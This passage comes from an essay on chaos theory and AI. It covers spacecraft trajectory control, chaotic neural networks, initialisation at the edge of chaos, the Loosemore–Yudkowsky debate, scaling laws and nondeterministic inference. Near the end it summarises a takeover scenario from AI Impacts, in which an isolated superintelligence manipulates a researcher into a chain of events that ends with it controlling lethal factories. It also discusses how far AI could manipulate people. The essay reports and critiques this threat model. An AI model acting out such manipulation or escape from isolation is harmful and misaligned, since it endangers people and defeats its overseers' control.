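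Robert Farquhar, who had promoted the mission at NASA, realised that the instability also made it possible to send the spacecraft somewhere else with very small manoeuvres. He proposed the comet Giacobini-Zinner. According to eoPortal, ISEE-3 still had enough fuel in June 1982 to change its speed by about 310 metres per second, out of 430 at launch. But *ICE Encounter Operations* (Fanelli and Morris, 1985) explains that it could not reach the comet without help from the Moon's gravity.

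On 10 June 1982 controllers fired the thrusters to take the spacecraft out of its orbit. Over the next 18 months it looped around the Earth and Moon and flew past the Moon five times. eoPortal counts 15 manoeuvres in this period, while Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015), a history of the flight, counts 37. The Moon supplied most of the energy, and the thrusters were mainly needed for steering. On 22 December 1983 the spacecraft passed about 120 kilometres above the Moon's surface and sped up from about 4,800 to 8,000 kilometres an hour. That gain of nearly 900 metres per second was almost three times what all its remaining fuel could have provided.

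On 11 September 1985 ISEE-3, by then renamed the International Cometary Explorer, became the first spacecraft to visit a comet, passing 7,862 kilometres from its nucleus. The controllers kept measuring and correcting its course rather than relying on a route worked out in 1982. According to Drew Ex Machina, the comet's activity shifted its orbit shortly before the encounter, and the controllers responded with a final change of 2.3 metres per second. In 2008 NASA estimated that the spacecraft had enough fuel left to change its velocity by about 150 metres per second. If both fuel estimates are right, the whole journey and all other thruster use after June 1982 took at most about 160 metres per second.

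Bollt (1995), in *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport*, counts the flight in hindsight as a practical use of chaos control. The mission planners knew the laws of gravity very precisely, so the flight is not evidence that people can control a system whose equations nobody knows. The ribbon is better evidence for that. The flight does show how little force may be needed to steer a sensitive system. In a simulation, Bollt found a chaotic route from the Earth to the Moon that needs 38 per cent less speed change than a comparable conventional one.

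Saving fuel this way usually makes the trip longer. In *From chaos, a new order*, Foust describes a proposed low-fuel route to the Moon that would have taken two years. By his account, the reaction at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was "very interesting, but who cares?", since a conventional flight takes three days.

### What a controller needs

Controlling a chaotic system requires measuring it, acting on it soon enough and having a local model good enough to choose the right action. The weather meets none of these conditions. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a lecture from around 1950 in which von Neumann hoped that people would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones with small, well-placed disturbances. Such a disturbance would change the later weather, but choosing one that produces sunshine in a given place next month would require measurements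 and calculations at least as good as those for a month-long forecast.

Delay can make a good control rule harmful. Suppose each measurement of the chaotic rule above arrives one step late, and the controller calculates the 9.3d adjustment from the old value. Deviations then grow by a factor of about 2.5 per step, compared with 1.8 without control. The controller can do better by predicting the present value from the old one, but each extra step of delay multiplies any measurement error by another 1.8. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* addresses this problem.

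Control also fails if the adjustable setting has no effect on the unstable motion. In the example, changing r works because it moves the next value by 0.194Δr. If the coefficient were close to zero instead of 0.194, the necessary change in r would be very large. Boccaletti and colleagues point out that this is why small adjustments cannot control some unstable points.

Systems with many independent variables are also harder to control. Learning a local model from recorded data requires the system to have come close to the same state before, which becomes rarer as the number of variables grows. If "close" means within the same tenth of each variable's range, there are a thousand possible regions with three variables and ten billion with ten. Bollt concluded that this growth seriously limits any conceivable computer that controls a system from recorded data alone. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues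 still described controlling patterns in systems spread out in space, such as turbulent fluids, as an open question.

The difficulty supports a modest version of the world argument. A machine among playing children can't rely on having seen nearly the same playground before. But it has to control itself, not hold the playground in a chosen state, and its own movements are much easier to measure and change than the children's. A person supervising the playground does much the same, watching and responding instead of forecasting the afternoon.

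### Training a chaotic network

Neural networks can be chaotic too. In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed networks in which every unit influences every other. They chose the connection strengths at random, with an average of zero and a typical size of g/√N, where N is the number of units and g is a number the designer can set. With 1,000 units and g equal to 1, the typical size is about 0.03.

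Each unit's activity fades by itself, while signals from other units push it up or down. If g is below 1, activity dies out across the whole network. If g is above 1, the signals keep the activity going, and in the limit of a very large network it is chaotic. A designer can therefore choose whether a large network will be chaotic by setting one number, even though they can't predict what any particular unit will do.

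In 2009, David Sussillo and Larry Abbott used this to train initially chaotic networks to produce chosen patterns over time, such as regular waves and the joint movements of a walking person. An output unit computed a weighted sum of the other units' activity, and its signal fed back into the network. Many times per cycle of the pattern, the training procedure compared the output with the target and immediately changed the weights to remove almost all of the error.

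These corrections had to be fast so that the output was nearly right from the start. The signal fed back into the network was then nearly right too, and it pulled the activity away from chaos and towards the desired pattern. This resembles the control of the ribbon, except that the corrections become part of the network. Sussillo and Abbott gradually found weights that no longer needed changing, and the network then kept producing the pattern by itself.

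Networks that were chaotic before training learned faster and more accurately than networks that started silent, and they resisted noise better. But if g was too large, the feedback could not suppress the chaos and training failed. Sussillo and Abbott also trained a network on one of the variables in Lorenz's 1963 equations. After training, its output soon diverged from the true path but still looked like a solution of the equations.

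These networks are a counterexample to the machine argument, because nobody could have predicted their detailed activity, yet they ended up doing what their designers specified. But the specification was simple. The designers knew the correct output at every moment, so they could correct the network immediately. Nobody has a target like that for thinking, so the experiment doesn't show how to train an intelligent network.

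### Starting weights for very deep networks

Most modern networks pass signals through a series of layers instead of around a loop. A layered network can still be treated as a dynamical system, with each layer as a step in time. Two slightly different inputs may become more or less alike as they pass through the layers. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google and Stanford used this idea to work out how to choose a network's weights before training.

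Ben Poole and colleagues calculated the effect of random weights in very wide networks in 2016. On average, each layer multiplies the square of a small difference between two inputs by a factor χ, where

χ = σ² × the average of φ′(z)²

Here σ sets the typical size of the weights, φ is the non-linear function that each unit applies, and φ′(z) is its slope at the unit's total input z. If χ is below 1, different inputs end up looking the same, which the researchers called the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, similar inputs end up looking unrelated, which they called the chaotic phase. A network with a fixed number of layers can't have sustained sensitivity, so "chaotic" describes what would happen if one kept adding layers. For a common S-shaped φ and no constant terms in the units' inputs, the boundary lies at σ = 1, the same threshold Sompolinsky and colleagues had found.

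The factor χ also matters for training. The training procedure works out how to change the early weights by sending an error signal backwards from the last layer, and each layer multiplies the square of that signal by χ. With χ at 0.9, a hundred layers shrink the square to about 0.00003 of its starting value, so the early layers learn almost nothing. With χ at 1.1, the square grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. In 2017 Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed that random networks could be trained only if signals could get through their full depth, and that this limit on depth disappeared at the boundary.

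In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with 10,000 layers. At that depth even a χ of 0.99 would shrink the square of the signal by a factor of more than 10^43. They had to put the network on the boundary and also choose weights that preserve the length of a signal in every direction, because signals can grow in some directions and vanish in others even when the average is 1. They did this without the shortcuts past layers and the rescaling between layers that earlier designers had used to reach great depths. They showed that networks this deep can learn, but a deeper network is not necessarily better.

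Here chaos theory helped researchers build a system. They predicted a statistical property of the network from a few settings, then used it to make training work. They did not predict the weights that training would find.

Similar calculations now exist for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer represents a text as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), and its attention layers update each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. In 2024 Aditya Cowsik and colleagues treated the tokens as interacting particles. Depending on the starting settings, the particles either collapsed together or pushed one another apart, and the boundary between these two outcomes separated order from chaos. Two exponents calculated before training, one for the particles and one for the error signals, predicted how well a transformer would perform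 after training. Performance was best when both were close to zero.

Alessio Giorlandino and Sebastian Goldt extended the theory in 2025 and identified two ways attention can fail at the start of training. Either all tokens become alike, or each attends to very few others and training becomes unstable. Their theory gives ranges of weights and shortcut strengths that avoid both. In the same year, Akiyoshi Tomihari and Ryo Karakida studied networks that apply attention repeatedly and found that rescaling the signals keeps the Lyapunov exponents close to zero, which coincided with good performance.

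These results support a practical rule for starting and running certain kinds of network. They are of little use for predicting how a trained model will answer a given question, although developers can often forecast its average error from its size and training data.

### Is the edge of chaos special?

Some researchers have made a much bigger claim, that complex computation takes place at the boundary between order and chaos and that evolving systems move towards that boundary. The physicist Norman Packard reported evidence for this in 1988. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to evolve cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of cells containing 0s and 1s, and its task was to turn every cell to 1 if more than half had started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. Each cell's next value depended only on its own value and those of the three nearest neighbours on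 each side, so finding the majority required combining information from across the row.

A rule for such an automaton is a table with 128 entries, one for each pattern of seven cells. Christopher Langton had suggested that the share of 1s in the table indicates how chaotic a typical rule is. Tables with very few or very many 1s usually produce dull behaviour, tables with about half 1s usually produce chaos, and the interesting rules lie in between. Packard reported that his evolved rules clustered in these in-between regions.

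Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment in 1993 and got a different result. Their evolved rules clustered where close to half of the entries are 1s. They argued that this should be expected because the task treats 0 and 1 alike, so a rule that does it well should have about as many 1s as 0s. The best rule then known for the task had exactly half. They concluded that Packard's result probably came from details of his genetic algorithm and not from any advantage of the edge of chaos.

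Their experiment shows that one measure of chaos, averaged over many rules, is a poor guide to what a particular rule can do, though it does not prove that the edge of chaos is useless for computation. A rule whose table is half 1s is usually chaotic, but the successful rules were not, because they had been selected for a particular task. The same caution applies to brains, where neuroscientists still disagree about how to recognise the critical point, and to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

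Shiyang Zhang and colleagues recently revived the idea in a different form. They trained separate language models to predict the behaviour of different cellular automata, then tested them on reasoning puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on complex automata did better than those trained on simple ones, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones. The researchers described this as a sweet spot for intelligence. But the study varied the complexity of the training data, so the result may help in choosing training examples, and it gives no reason to think that the models themselves must operate at the edge of chaos.

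## From 2005: from Loosemore's objection to large language models

AI researchers often lacked a training target like Sussillo and Abbott's, so they chose parts that seemed suited to thought and put them together. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore argued that this method was bound to go wrong. Like Landgrebe and Smith, he drew on complexity science, but he believed that people could build AGI and wrote that "chaos theory has no relevance to AI".

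### Parts and wholes

Loosemore (2005) wrote *The Relevance of Complex Systems* for SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. He considered systems made of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. He said that most of them behave chaotically, some get stuck in one state as soon as they are switched on, and a few produce orderly large-scale patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the units' rules. He used the capitalized term "Complex Systems" only for these few.

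Loosemore's example was the Game of Life. Its short rules produce gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid, and guns, which emit a steady stream of gliders. He doubted that anyone would ever find equations for deriving a complete catalogue of such patterns from the rules. A program could list gliders without deriving them, by trying every small pattern and checking whether it reappears somewhere else.

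He thought AI researchers were ignoring this gap between rules and patterns. Many people on the list favoured Bayesian inference, a method for revising the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. They wanted a machine that reasoned this way as a whole, so they planned to build it from parts that did too. Loosemore replied that complex systems do not behave like their parts, and that a machine whose parts and whole both followed Bayesian rules would be a freak. He expected it to run well for a while on knowledge that programmers had arranged for it, then seize up as it learned for itself. He compared this to covering a gently curved surface with flat tiles, where the first few seem to fit but later ones do not.

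In a message the next day, Loosemore said outright that he was not claiming AGI was impossible. His conclusion was about how to research it. In a 2007 paper he called for systematic experiments to discover how the mechanisms inside an intelligent system affect its overall performance. He wanted software that would let a researcher build a hundred designs, give them all the same data and compare the results within a week.

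Loosemore therefore accepted only part of the prediction premise. He agreed that engineers who cannot derive a system's behaviour from its parts cannot work backwards from the behaviour they want to a design. But they can still try many designs and keep the ones that work.

His evidence that intelligence is complex in his sense was indirect. In 2008 he listed four warning signs: the parts of a system remember, change over time, have individual identities, and affect one another non-linearly. He said that no engineer had ever made such a system conform to behaviour chosen in advance. Other people on the mailing lists named working AI programs with all four features, and by one critic's account he then limited the claim to powerful general systems. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, was more cautious, adding in a postscript that the signs of complexity were overwhelming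 but that he might turn out to be wrong.

Loosemore also welcomed a physics result by Mile Gu and colleagues, who had found that some properties of idealised materials cannot be derived from the interactions between their particles. However, the materials were infinitely large, and Barrow, a scientist who commented on the work, said it was not clear what the result meant for finite ones. Moore's particle raises the same difficulty.

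### Yudkowsky and Wilson reply

Loosemore was arguing mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wanted to design a machine that would reliably be friendly to people. Yudkowsky had asked for one example of chaos theory helping anyone predict a specific outcome better than chance. Loosemore replied that he had been talking about complex systems all along, but he gave no example of a successful prediction.

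Yudkowsky also said that Loosemore had misunderstood the purpose of Bayesian theory. It measures how well a mind reasons, much as a theory of lift lets an engineer measure how well a wing works without supplying the design of an aeroplane. He offered to show how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle any subtlety of intelligence that Loosemore could name.

Loosemore thought this offer proved his point. Ancient astronomers explained the planets' motions with epicycles, circles that ride on other circles. With enough epicycles they could have matched any path, but this did not mean that epicycles moved the planets. Yudkowsky replied that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If ellipses took too much computation, astronomers might have to use epicycles as an approximation, but they should still know that the planets really move in ellipses.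 In his analogy, the ellipses stood for Bayesian reasoning and the epicycles for a practical program that approximates it.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky were answering different questions, and language models later gave each of them some support. Developers train these models by scoring the probabilities they assign to the next word, and the score is best on average when those probabilities are accurate. Probability theory therefore provides a standard for judging the behaviour of the whole model, as Yudkowsky proposed. But the model's parts multiply, add and apply simple non-linear functions, none of which looks like Bayesian reasoning, and nobody derived the trained weights from probability theory.

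Yudkowsky conceded that people build some technology without understanding it, but he refused to work that way because he wanted a guarantee that the machine would be safe. His ally Michael Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, explained that they did not need to predict everything the machine did, only that its goals would stay within certain bounds. Wilson thought building AI by emergence was entirely possible, "given enough brute force, neuroscience and/or luck", but a very bad idea.

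Wilson was doubtful about the plan to test a hundred designs a week. He argued that people cannot invent designs that fast, so the hundred would have to be either very simple or very similar. He added that trial and error was not new in AI. In the Eurisko project, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of rules of thumb in a program that also modified itself.

### Let the machine tune itself

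The argument continued on a mailing list about AGI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was developing a system called Novamente, agreed with Loosemore that an AGI would contain a lot of complexity and that people probably could not set all its parameters by hand. But he argued that the system could tune itself. The part that does the tuning would also need tuning, but Goertzel argued that each part needs only a tuner slightly less complex than itself, so a chain of tuners can end in something simple. He admitted that he had no proof of this, and pointed out that Loosemore's case also rested on intuition.

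Loosemore replied with an example. Suppose a system stores a number with each statement to show how true it is, such as 0.9 for "I like cats", and this scheme fails when the system grows. Perhaps the only designs that work store no such numbers, and truth can be calculated from the activity of many connected symbols. Adjusting the numbers in the first design would never lead the system to abandon them, because that requires a new design. Ratcliff was not convinced, because the second design would also have to adjust something when it learned about a new cat.

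Loosemore proposed avoiding such dead ends by staying close to the human mind, because evolution has already searched a huge number of alternatives. Porter answered in December 2007 that researchers should start building on ordinary computers and see what worked. They would probably have to make significant revisions, which he considered normal for a new kind of software.

Modern training uses a far simpler tuner than the one Goertzel suggested. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The same rule works for a thousand weights or a trillion. People still have to choose some settings, such as the step size, but few enough that they can find good values by experiment.

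Loosemore was right that this procedure cannot replace the design it is tuning. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 after trying out alternatives, and no earlier network would have turned into one through training. But tuning can do more than he expected within a suitable design. A transformer has no truth values like those in his first design, but in 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a simple calculation on a language model's internal activity could estimate whether the model was processing a true or a false statement. Training had produced something that looks a lot like his second design.

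### How the forecast fared

Loosemore described the alternative to his method as starting with something that works in narrow circumstances and adjusting it until it works in general. He thought researchers who did this would keep making adjustments without getting closer to that goal. Large language models partly support his view and partly contradict it.

Developers of large language models do experiment rather than derive their designs. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google tried several non-linear functions in one type of layer and found that some beat the usual ones. Shazeer had no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many later language models use one of these functions. Loosemore had similarly predicted that working designs might contain mechanisms nobody could have deduced in advance. He had also moved towards neural networks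 himself. In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* (2013), he proposed studying large families of models with adjustable parameters, within a framework that generalised them.

Two of Loosemore's other points have held up badly. Transformers are not close copies of the human mind, although they learn from text that people wrote. He also warned that a design that works on a small scale may fail on a larger one, but language models have improved so regularly with size that developers can forecast part of the improvement.

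A neural network in training looks like a system that engineers should be unable to direct, judging by Loosemore's four signs. Its connections change, each has its own weight, those weights retain traces of earlier training, and the units are non-linear. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this counterexample by classing such networks as logic systems. Loosemore could only say that the networks are less complex than they look, or that engineers can direct some complex systems.

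### Scaling laws

Developers measure a language model's errors in training by its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln p is about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss L falls smoothly as the amount of computation C increases:

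L ≈ (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant, and the formula assumes that developers choose the best model size for each amount of computation. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A thousandfold increase cuts the loss by 29 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. A small cut can still matter. For example, if the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.78, the typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.5 to 16.9 per cent.

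This formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that enough computation would make text perfectly predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, used a formula with a floor, which they fitted to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other terms are the loss added by having too small a model or too little text.

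The new formula changed how developers divided computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with a similar amount of computation. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, but their own fit supported the same balance between size and text.

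OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code before the model was finished. It did this by extrapolating from smaller models that used a ten-thousandth of the computation.

More recent work extends this to reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and reward successful attempts. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Performance followed an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, rising quickly and then levelling off. By fitting this curve, they could predict the results of a run of up to 100,000 processor hours. The ceiling differed between training methods, so developers need to estimate from a small experiment both where a method will level off and how fast it improves.

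Researchers measured the exponent of 0.05 rather than deriving it from the rules for a transformer's units, much as Lorenz's imaginary investigator could learn a forecasting rule from recorded peaks alone. Scaling laws are therefore the kind of regularity that Loosemore expected, visible in the whole system but hard to derive from its parts. However, he did not expect such a regularity to make the usual method of starting small and scaling up so dependable.

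The laws forecast only an average, however, and not which questions a model will get wrong.

### Fifty training runs

Before training starts, a program fills the network with random weights and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed determines both. If training were sensitive to these choices in every respect, two runs with different seeds would produce models with little in common.

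van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, tested this with 50 training runs. They used five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten seeds for each. Everything else stayed the same, including the collection of text, about 300 billion tokens, and the 143,000 steps of training.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose scores fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Their loss had also jumped suddenly during training, which did not happen in any other run. All the models went through similar stages and began giving better-than-random answers after roughly 1,000 steps, whatever their size.

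Individual answers varied much more, so two models can have the same score and get different questions right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between models, is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Between models that differed only in their seeds, kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then settled at around 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

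These models were tiny by current standards, and none of them did better than guessing on the harder tests. Larger models might give different results, though they usually make fewer mistakes and so have less room to disagree.

Models with nearly equal average scores can also differ in what they have learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of one language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "the judge thanked the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

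The runs differed only in the seed, which affected the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. A model that attended to word order and one that mostly checked whether the same words appeared could do equally well on the ordinary questions, so training did not favor either. Developers can train several models and keep the best, but this helps with such a difference only if they have thought to test for it.

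### Identical prompts, different answers

After training, a language model is a program with fixed weights that calculates probabilities for the next token. Chat services usually choose each token at random according to these probabilities, so answers vary by design. If the developer sets the "temperature" to zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and the same prompt should produce the same answer, but often the answers still differ.

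Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded that year. Its researchers asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

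The cause begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

Thinking Machines showed that the order in which graphics processors finish their additions was not the main cause of the problem. Its researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and the results matched down to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed the processors because they do thousands of additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time.

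The programmer Willison (2025) highlighted the actual explanation in a note on the work. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the software splits up the additions, and so how it rounds them. Turing had said that one can predict a discrete machine from its state and input signals. Here the input includes how many other people are using the service.

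The researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, all 1,000 answers were then identical, but one test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

A rounding difference can change the text only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. If the choice changes, the new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the answer may be different. Similarly, in Monteforte and Wolf's simulated neurons, tiny disturbances die out, but one extra spike puts the network on a different trajectory.

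This sensitivity is real, but both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. In other cases, diverging answers may differ in quality, and a user who needs the same answer each time has to accept slower software. A service can still be useful when its answers vary, just as a doctor can be useful without explaining an illness in the same words each time.

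### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that some of a model's abilities do not grow smoothly with computation, even when its loss falls smoothly. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better.

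This could have rescued part of Loosemore's case. Developers would know that a larger model would have a lower loss, but not what it could do until they had built it.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit arithmetic answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only when all five are right, the score is p^5.

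| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The test score barely rises as accuracy per digit goes from 50 to 70 per cent, and then it rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods that give no partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable scoring method.

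This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five. A forecaster who knows which quantity improves smoothly can work out when the useful ability will arrive, but it isn't always obvious in advance which quantity to measure.

Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a particular threshold, even if the score gives partial credit. Loss is therefore useful for forecasting, but only after somebody has found the threshold for the task. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without the extra training. In some cases they could predict this for models that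 used up to four times as much computation, a much shorter extrapolation than the ten-thousandfold one for GPT-4's loss.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a sudden change in a network's performance. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon memorised the examples, but only much later, and abruptly, did it start getting new ones right. By examining the weights, they found that the network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add numbers by combining the rotations. They then measured how much of this method was in place at each stage of training, and found that it had been building up gradually long before the test score improved.

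In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that a jump in a score is not enough for emergence as complexity science uses the word. A system has emergent properties if a simpler description of the whole can replace the details of the parts, as temperature and pressure can replace the positions of a gas's molecules. By that standard, the rotations in Nanda and colleagues' network are a better candidate than GPT-3's arithmetic scores, because a few rotations account for what thousands of weights do. Nobody derived the rotations from the rules of training, and the researchers found them only by analyzing a network that already worked.

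## From 2019: what unpredictability limits

Scaling laws let developers forecast a language model's average error but not its individual answers. Several writers have drawn weaker conclusions from this kind of unpredictability than Landgrebe and Smith do. Some argue that chaos limits what an AI can foresee about the world, however intelligent it is. Others argue that people cannot foresee what an AI more intelligent than themselves will do, and Yampolskiy (2019) offered a short proof of this in *Unpredictability of AI*. Neither argument implies that building such an AI is impossible.

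### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, used pinball in 2023 to show how chaos limits prediction. Its simplified table has three disks of radius R at the corners of a triangle, with a gap of L between any two. The ball moves without friction and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

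Suppose the ball's path runs a distance b to one side of a parallel line through the disk's centre. It strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ, and it leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line along which it arrived. A small error db in the path changes θ by db/(R cos θ), and the outgoing direction changes by twice that. The ball then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, and the error widens all the way. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce turns an error of db into at least

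(2L/R) db

AI Impacts took R to be 2 cm and L to be 5 cm, so the error grows at least fivefold per bounce, even if it starts at the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 6 | 0.0016 mm |
| 9 | 0.2 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk may miss it. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence can predict this game more than 12 bounces ahead. If the ball is placed to within a thousandth of a millimetre, far more precisely than a real machine manages, its path can be predicted for only about six bounces.

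The limit of 12 bounces is less fundamental than AI Impacts suggests. The group argues that atomic precision is the best possible because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. But a pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for a ball that heavy moving at a metre per second, the principle allows errors about ten million times smaller than an atom. By the fivefold rule, this gives roughly 22 bounces. In practice, heat makes the atoms in the ball and the disks jiggle, which would spoil the forecast much sooner. Even without that jiggling, a ten-million-fold gain in precision would add only ten bounces.

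Even so, some people are much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce wouldn't have to avoid them. Like the experimenters who steadied the magnetic ribbon, that player would need to predict only one bounce ahead, and a measuring error of 0.1 mm would grow to about 0.5 mm before the next correction.

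### Plans that need exact prediction

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Researchers keep the AI isolated and only talk to it. It makes a remark that leads a researcher to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with the AI controlling factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because some event in the chain would depend on a chaotic system, and the AI could not know how it would turn out. The group adds that few people's worries about AI rest on this story.

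It is more useful to ask how much better than humans anything could be at a given task. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no AI can do better. Chess left plenty of room above the best human players, and computers have outplayed them since 1997. No person or AI can predict a pinball's path very far ahead.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that pursuing long-term goals is more like playing pinball than chess. They say detailed prediction fails over long periods, so everyone falls back on rules of thumb, and extra intelligence counts for less. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They inferred that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts doubts this, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult and intelligence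 helps with it. The Swedish pattern could also arise because politicians and executives need other talents, such as charisma, and few people have every talent.

AI Impacts also suspected that chaos makes people harder to manipulate. It put the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons at under a second, so a machine could not test arguments on an exact simulation of somebody and pick the one that works. But salespeople and election campaigners persuade people without such simulations, by relying on what usually works on people of a certain kind, and a machine could learn that too. AI Impacts thought the limit on how far people can be manipulated might be fairly low, but said it had not yet looked at the obvious evidence, which is how far people have managed to brainwash one another.

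The broader problem with arguments of this kind is that they apply just as well to humans. Planning requires prediction, chaotic systems are everywhere, and nobody can predict them for long. If that were enough to keep an AI from achieving much, it would have kept people from running railways or vaccinating children. People manage by relying on the predictable parts of the world and correcting their plans as they go, and an AI can do both. To show that an AI could not do them far better, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is. That is hard to believe, since it would mean human science was about to stall. But this argument does not establish how much structure is left to find, and the amount surely varies by subject.

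### Weather as a test

Weather is a good place to look for unused structure because the atmosphere is chaotic and experts have worked on forecasting it for decades. AI Impacts called weather the classic example of chaos in nature and wrote that predicting it more than ten days ahead is impossible.

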